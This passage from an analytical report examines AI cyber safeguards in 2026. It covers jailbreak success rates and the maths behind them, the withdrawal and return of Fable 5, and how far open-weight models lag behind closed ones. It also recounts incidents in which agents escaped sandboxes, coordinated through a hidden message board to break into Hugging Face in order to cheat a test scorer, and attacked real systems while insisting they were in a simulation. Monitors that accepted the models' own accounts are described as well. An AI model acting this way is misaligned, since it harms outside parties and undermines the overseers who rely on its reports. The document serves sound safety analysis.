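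That improvement was limited to biology, one of the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer's results on weapons are therefore weak evidence of how well its safeguards would stop a hacker or a fraudster. The institute also found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Robustness depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the defences.

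In Clymer and colleagues' formula, spending seven hours to find a universal jailbreak would hardly delay a skilled attacker planning a project of several months. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, so these safeguards protect mainly against people who can't find a jailbreak themselves and can't get one from somebody who has.

Fable 5's tests covered hacking. Its classifiers blocked all progress on offensive tasks when nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic reports that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent the model single harmful requests, some combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. An automated attacker that had 400 turns and could restart whenever it was blocked did worse against Fable 5 than against earlier Claude models. Most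 of the attacker's tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. However, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing.

Even if testers search for a thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the rate of finds could still be fairly high. If every hour of searching were equally likely to succeed, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak every 330 hours or so. At that rate, 1,000 skilled people each spending ten hours a week on the model after its release would find about 30 in the first week. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this length could not establish that.

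### Twenty tries at 8.5 per cent

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers and account checks that surround it. OpenAI says Astra is also more robust than Sol over long exchanges.

An 8.5 per cent failure rate sounds low, but users can try more than once. If each try has a chance q of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

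1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Tries | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 20 | 83% | Over 99.99% |

By this calculation, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 83 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. To bring that down to 1 per cent, the model would have to refuse about 99.95 per cent of the time, or fail only once in 2,000 tries.

Real tries are not independent, however. If Astra always complied with 8.5 per cent of jailbreaks and never with the rest, someone who repeated the same jailbreak 20 times would have only an 8.5 per cent chance of success. Attackers who vary their approach will do better, so the true chance of getting past the model's refusals alone in 20 tries probably lies between 8.5 and 83 per cent.

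The calculation also leaves out the other safeguards. If a classifier catches nine in ten of the harmful replies that Astra would otherwise give, and does so independently of the model, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries falls from 83 to 16 per cent. If each failed try also carries a 10 per cent chance of a ban, and banned users give up, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Even one success may be of little use, because a serious attack usually needs help with many steps.

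Safeguards can fail together. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's screening programs and refusal training blocked largely the same requests. If a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training also tends to get past the screening programs, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

A working jailbreak is more dangerous when it is shared, because everyone who receives it can skip the search. Red-teamers found about one serious jailbreak per 200,000 attempts against the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. That rate is low, but a million attempts of the same quality would produce about five. The risk then depends mostly on how far those five spread and how soon the developer blocks them.

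Before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had tested how quickly it could respond to new jailbreaks. It took some of the jailbreaks that red-teamers had found, had a language model write variations on them, and retrained its classifiers on the results. The success rate of jailbreaks from later in the same exercise fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and checking the result took one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days. Retraining also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic warned that some jailbreaks would expose deeper weaknesses that take weeks or months to fix.

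### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government took it off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the government issued an export control order on 12 June 2026. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

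Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which unlock only particular behaviour, and that no leading company could release a new model if one such jailbreak were enough to recall it. Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but wants them to use it through a fair and transparent legal process.

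Over the next two weeks, Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. In terms of the earlier formula, the jailbreak had added nothing to an attacker's chance of success with these particular flaws.

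This was the right comparison, and it is strong evidence that the reported results were harmless. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because success on easy flaws doesn't show whether the same method would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the model's special abilities. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its reasons for imposing the order, so the public record of the dispute comes mostly from Anthropic.

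Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak fell within its "safety margin". It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error lets through something harmless instead of something dangerous. Anthropic had responded similarly to another claim that month. SecurityWeek reports that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that he had only got round the model's conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack.

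That reply shows how little Anthropic relies on the model's own refusals. It expects determined users to persuade Fable 5 to comply and counts on the classifiers to stop the resulting output. OpenAI also uses classifiers, but it put much of its new effort for Astra into making the model refuse more reliably.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

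The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging, on a model that many users already found too restrictive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in the model's first days, the question "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic made its product worse for ordinary programmers to block a method that, by its own account, had given attackers nothing new, probably because it had to do so to get the model back.

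The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can get it. A jailbreak that is already public scores the maximum on the last factor, so the rating reflects the danger of sharing better than any refusal rate does.

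A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, however widely it works. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. This scoring is a sensible way to decide which reports need an urgent response. But a jailbreak's score will fall as rival models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much damage with it.

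## What can still go wrong if the deployed model refuses every harmful request?

Even if a developer's model refused every harmful request, however cleverly worded, a criminal could still download someone else's model and remove its refusals. A spy could steal the developer's model and run it without the classifiers. The model might also break into a company's network on its own initiative while working on a legitimate task for its user.

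### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, but attackers may not need to. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performs similarly. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. By July 2026 it was 4 months on 70 separate hacking tasks and 7 months on simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may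 be slightly shorter.

Kimi's progress shows how quickly an open model can catch up. In July the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score. K3 produced no full exploits, while the best models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company then gave K3 much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, and released the result in October as K3.1 Pro.

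Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports the results behind the AI Security Institute's finding that K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. The two models evidently have similar hacking ability, though ten attempts are too few to say which is better, and no human defenders were watching either network.

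| Open-weight model | Weights released | Performs like | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on separate tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on networks | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Planned for late August 2026 | The best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months | AISI |

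The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, thought the model was so good at exploiting flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

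In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 arrived about a month before that period began. One model doesn't confirm a forecast about many companies, but Anthropic was not exaggerating how soon the ability would spread.

The best closed models have meanwhile improved. Both Astra models took over a network called Zero Energy, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the Astra models' level in 2027.

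### What are guardrails worth once an open model catches up?

In the formula for added harm, a freely available model of equal skill raises c₀, the chance that an attack succeeds without the developer's model, to c. The guardrails on Mythos 5 then protect almost nobody from an attacker who can run K3.1 Pro. Running it takes some effort, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill more than a terabyte even when compressed. But an attacker can rent the computers, and the institute spent only about $42 on each successful attack.

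Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues, partly from tests of Kimi 2.5, that open models had already made it pointless to restrict Mythos. The argument was premature if it means that open models had matched Mythos, because even K3, a later model than Kimi 2.5, still couldn't complete any of the 41 browser exploits in July. Since November, the argument has been much stronger for Mythos 5, but it doesn't yet apply to Astra.

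Guardrails also give defenders time to patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers with unrestricted access to a new model would do $2 billion of extra damage in the first month, and that patching reduces the monthly damage by 10 per cent each month. The total would eventually approach $20 billion. If guardrails keep attackers from using the model for five months while defenders patch at the same rate, the damage starts at about $1.2 billion a month and totals about $11.8 billion, which is $8.2 billion less. If defenders do nothing in those five months, the delay only postpones the full $20 billion.

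How much the five months help depends on patching, so a software company in Project Glasswing benefits far more than a hospital that has not installed last year's fixes.

Some people doubt that there was a disaster to postpone. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Lambert had pointed out that GLM-5.3, which he considered Mythos-class, had been available for over a month with little visible effect. Disclosures of critical flaws in popular software then surged, in what some people called Black October, and reports of hacks increased.

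Lambert now says "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period, but he still expects existing trouble to accelerate and does not expect a collapse. He cites an exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited a malicious website. An attacker would still have to set up the site and get victims to visit it.

Intrusions can go unnoticed for months, so a lack of reported damage soon after a release is weak evidence of safety. A surge in disclosures is also ambiguous, because defenders publish flaws they find, and Lambert doesn't show that open models caused the hacks. A five-month head start hinders attackers somewhat and gives defenders time to work, and the fact that the worst predictions have not come true so far is a poor reason to give it up.

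### Can a developer restore inability?

The developer of an open-weight model can instead try to make it unable to help with harmful requests by removing dangerous material from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how they filtered the training text for material on biological threats. A list of keywords picked out documents that might be relevant, and a classifier then examined those more closely. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computing. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology.

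O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps, using 300 million tokens (word fragments). The models still resisted relearning it, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model might be better at working out what its training data left out. Filtering therefore brings the model's capabilities back towards what a person could do with a search engine, which is roughly what an inability argument requires, but it is less of an obstacle to a skilled user who already has the right documents.

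That weakness is much more serious for hacking. Someone who wants to break into a payment company's software can give the model the software, and the model then relies mostly on its skill with code. A developer can't leave programming out of the training data, as it could a paper about a virus, without making the model worse at ordinary work.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this model with one trained on everything, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model was given the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to use the flaw to run code of its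 choice.

The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the filtered one on 81 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but an attacker with 100 flaws would still expect to exploit 81 of them. K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on the institute's networks despite the filtering. Moonshot defends the release on other grounds. It says the model lags behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders examine old code. Outsiders can't check the first claim against Moonshot's internal test.

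### Stolen models

Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model, but doesn't have to wait months for open models to catch up. The thief gets the newest abilities, possibly from a model that the developer has judged too dangerous to release.

The damage from a stolen model depends on who steals it. A state has good reason to keep the model to itself, so its dangerous abilities may not spread to ordinary criminals. But if the thief publishes the weights, the developer can't recall them, and vetting customers no longer limits who can use that model.

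Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves their networks, because the files are so large. These limits depend on the security around them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own models got full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well those models could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack OpenAI or break into Hugging Face. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would block such work for a customer, and it relied on sandboxes without internet access to contain the models.

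OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training. In May an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) needed a file it couldn't reach. It asked for the file in a note it left on a server that the sandboxes used to install software. Other agents found the note and left their own, and by the end of the month some had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled a later security alert didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

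OpenAI's technical report describes another missed chance. On 27 June a monitoring tool led staff to agents that were using the server as a message board and a way into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

The next day, agents set up a new message board and found another route to the internet. They used login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack.

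METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

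The agents' most common reason for joining was to cheat on the test. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting anything, but they had read that the scorer might reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in couldn't have improved their results.

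OpenAI had helped create this behaviour. In training, it had sometimes rewarded models that finished a task by breaking the rules, because its graders missed the cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Some agents declined to take part and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after a different agent posted a message telling it to.

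### Four incidents at Anthropic

The break-in led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July. Anthropic added a fourth in September, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

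| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
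| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September the company regretted taking Claude's word for this. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier conversation.

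Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result may overstate how often they would do this on the real internet.

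Similar lapses have occurred elsewhere. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, every model the AI Security Institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the institute. In that test, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

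### Would the public safeguards have stopped them?

In September OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. According to its technical report, the classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. The report also gives two results that OpenAI calls preliminary. The standard instructions and harness for Codex, its coding tool, cut attacks on off-limits systems to less than 1 per cent of their earlier rate, and a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

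The claim is probably true for an ordinary customer, but mainly because the classifiers would have blocked a request for hundreds of exploits before the models could start cheating. This reasoning applies less to approved security testers, for whom OpenAI deliberately lifts some of those blocks.

A hundredfold reduction in attacks is also less reassuring when agents share what they find. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. But a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and passed them to the rest.

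OpenAI adds that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging for the future, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using knowledge of the incident, so the result isn't evidence about the safeguards it had in July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the broader claim either, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

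Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The program that checks Claude Code's actions when it works unattended would have stopped two of them. A new monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation. A safeguard that relies on a model's own account of its actions can evidently repeat the model's mistakes.

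OpenAI later built a trap by placing tempting security systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none, although Astra solved some tasks legitimately. The cyber safeguards weren't blocking anything in these tests, so the difference comes from the models themselves.

That is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI was trying to fix. But the setting was simulated, and a model that recognises a test may be more careful there than elsewhere. Even at the 0.07 per cent rate that GPT-6 Cyber showed in OpenAI's similar exercise, about one agent among 1,200 would attack a forbidden target.

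### When a harmless request leads to a harmful method

The Hugging Face incident grew out of a hacking test, but some of the behaviour behind it first appeared in ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The agent couldn't open the online files it needed, so it tried to break through the software server to reach them. The first note on the message board came from an agent looking for a missing protein database. Another agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, found no button for it, and took full control of the machine to change it.

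No safeguard against harmful requests would have caught these cases, because asking a model to fill in a spreadsheet is harmless. Refusal training teaches a model to judge what the user wants, but the harm here came from a step the model chose itself, often hours into a task, after the permitted methods had failed. A developer has to train the model to stop or ask for help at that point, and monitor its actions in case it doesn't.

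In the formula for misuse, N is the number of attempts by people who want to do harm, but when a model picks its own harmful methods, N becomes the number of tasks that anyone gives it. If customers gave a model 10 million tasks a day and it broke into an outside system in one out of every million, there would be ten break-ins a day with no malicious user involved.

### Risk before release

Capability tests run with safeguards off now expose outsiders to the model when it is least restrained, and training exposes them even earlier. A research model that no customer could use broke into Hugging Face.

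Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if its partner's test environment had been properly cut off from the internet. Isolation is the first repair to make, but OpenAI had isolated its sandboxes, and its models still escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Relying on a sandbox therefore means relying partly on the model not being good enough at hacking to escape. This is another inability argument, and it weakens with each new model.

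OpenAI has since added more layers of isolation and paused some training while it did so. It now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests that model with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That limit would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took about a day to get from the exposed credentials to running code on Hugging Face's servers. But on 27 June the alarm worked, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

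## Can developers be held to their own lines?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue even though an alarm had shown that agents were using a server as a way into the network. People outside the company didn't know, so they couldn't object. Companies make most threshold decisions in much the same way. The company that will earn money from a model writes the threshold, runs the tests, and judges whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

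At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it thinks a release calls for it and suitable testers are available. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's corporate restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit meant to oversee the company is doing so less closely than agreed, though it admits that much of the evidence is not public.

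Outsiders objected to this arrangement well before OpenAI rated a model Critical. In 2025, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the threshold itself. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. A drug company runs its own trials, but a regulator decides whether it may sell the drug. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set and check AI thresholds.

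### What Anthropic stopped promising

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, dropped that wording. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the general form of if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

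Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on what its rivals do. It promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. If a model could sabotage high-stakes work, Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them. The more demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. They include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic does not promise to achieve alone.

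Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

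These reasons reflect a worry that a pause by one company might achieve little. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies have equal numbers of users and that misuse of each company's model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one company withdraws its model and its users don't switch to another, the total falls from four points to three. If they do switch, the total stays at four, and it could rise if the other companies are less careful. The argument is weaker for accidents during training, because a model that a company isn't running can't break out of its sandbox, whatever rivals do.

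Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a Risk Report published every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company went ahead. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the published text.

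Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, say their reaction was rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its commitment to pause and actually paused, which by Anthropic's own reasoning would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment but used an exception already in the policy, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why, which is the option they prefer. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

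Williams and Freund's most serious criticism is that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking a promise to pause would cause a scandal, and keeping it would be a sacrifice that signals the danger is real. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release would cause much less alarm. They add that Anthropic will largely be "grading its own homework", that it let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was, and that other companies may now weaken their own promises.

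Anthropic's conduct in August supports the last of these worries. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it had no need to pause as long as the safeguards described there held. It did not revise its first, milder judgement of the break-ins by its own models until September. A pause might still have been unnecessary, but the company had misjudged its models' behaviour while vouching for its safeguards, and an independent reviewer might have noticed the error.

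### When a rival is less careful

The exception in Anthropic's old policy had grown over time. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Under the second version, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate. So the promise to pause depended on rivals long before version 3.0 made this obvious.

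Under Version 3.0, Anthropic also starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is similar. These commitments could improve safeguards across the industry, but only if some company strengthens its own first.

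OpenAI's framework has an exception too. If another developer produces a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, so a forecast that a rival will soon get there is not enough. Three conditions then apply:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
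- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to back this up.

These terms are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, but the last condition gives little protection when the comparison is with the least careful rival. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks that British government testers gave it, and anyone can run it without a classifier. Almost any safeguard is more protective than that. Most of the protection would have to come from the condition about overall risk, which would allow OpenAI to relax the safeguards on a model no better than Kimi, but not on Astra, which can do much more.

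OpenAI didn't invoke the exception when it announced that Astra was ready for release. But its advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI making the public announcement that the exception requires.

Companies could avoid the problem by agreeing to hold back together, but that carries a legal risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

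### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework still commits the company to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first test of this rule. Much of the work that OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results.

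| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What its framework required | What OpenAI could decide |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | Security controls for models rated High, but no pause | Whether to pause, and for how long |
| From 7 August, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Extra safeguards during development if it expected the model to be Critical | Which work could continue |
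| It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | The same extra safeguards, if it expected the resulting model to be Critical | When the safeguards were good enough |
| It released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Whether they did |
| It stopped one training run on 20 September, then paused other work on its most capable models until 1 October | A review of safeguards that were not working as expected | Whether to pause the other work, and when to resume |

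The promise to halt never stopped all work on Astra. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day it announced that it suspected the model was Critical, and work that met those controls could continue. This fits the wording of the rule, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. The framework separately requires the safeguards to be sufficient during development, but OpenAI also judges that. It restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

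In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had not finished that update when it rated Astra, and it used the 2025 conditions. The framework also calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a level it must reach, but OpenAI's announcement about Astra gave no such levels.

Releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical therefore broke no rule. OpenAI had also been strengthening the safeguards for weeks, so the release was less hasty than it sounds. The short interval mattered more to outsiders. OpenAI had promised to publish the details of its safety tests at launch, so the public got the full evidence at about the same time as the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company would not say when the release would be.

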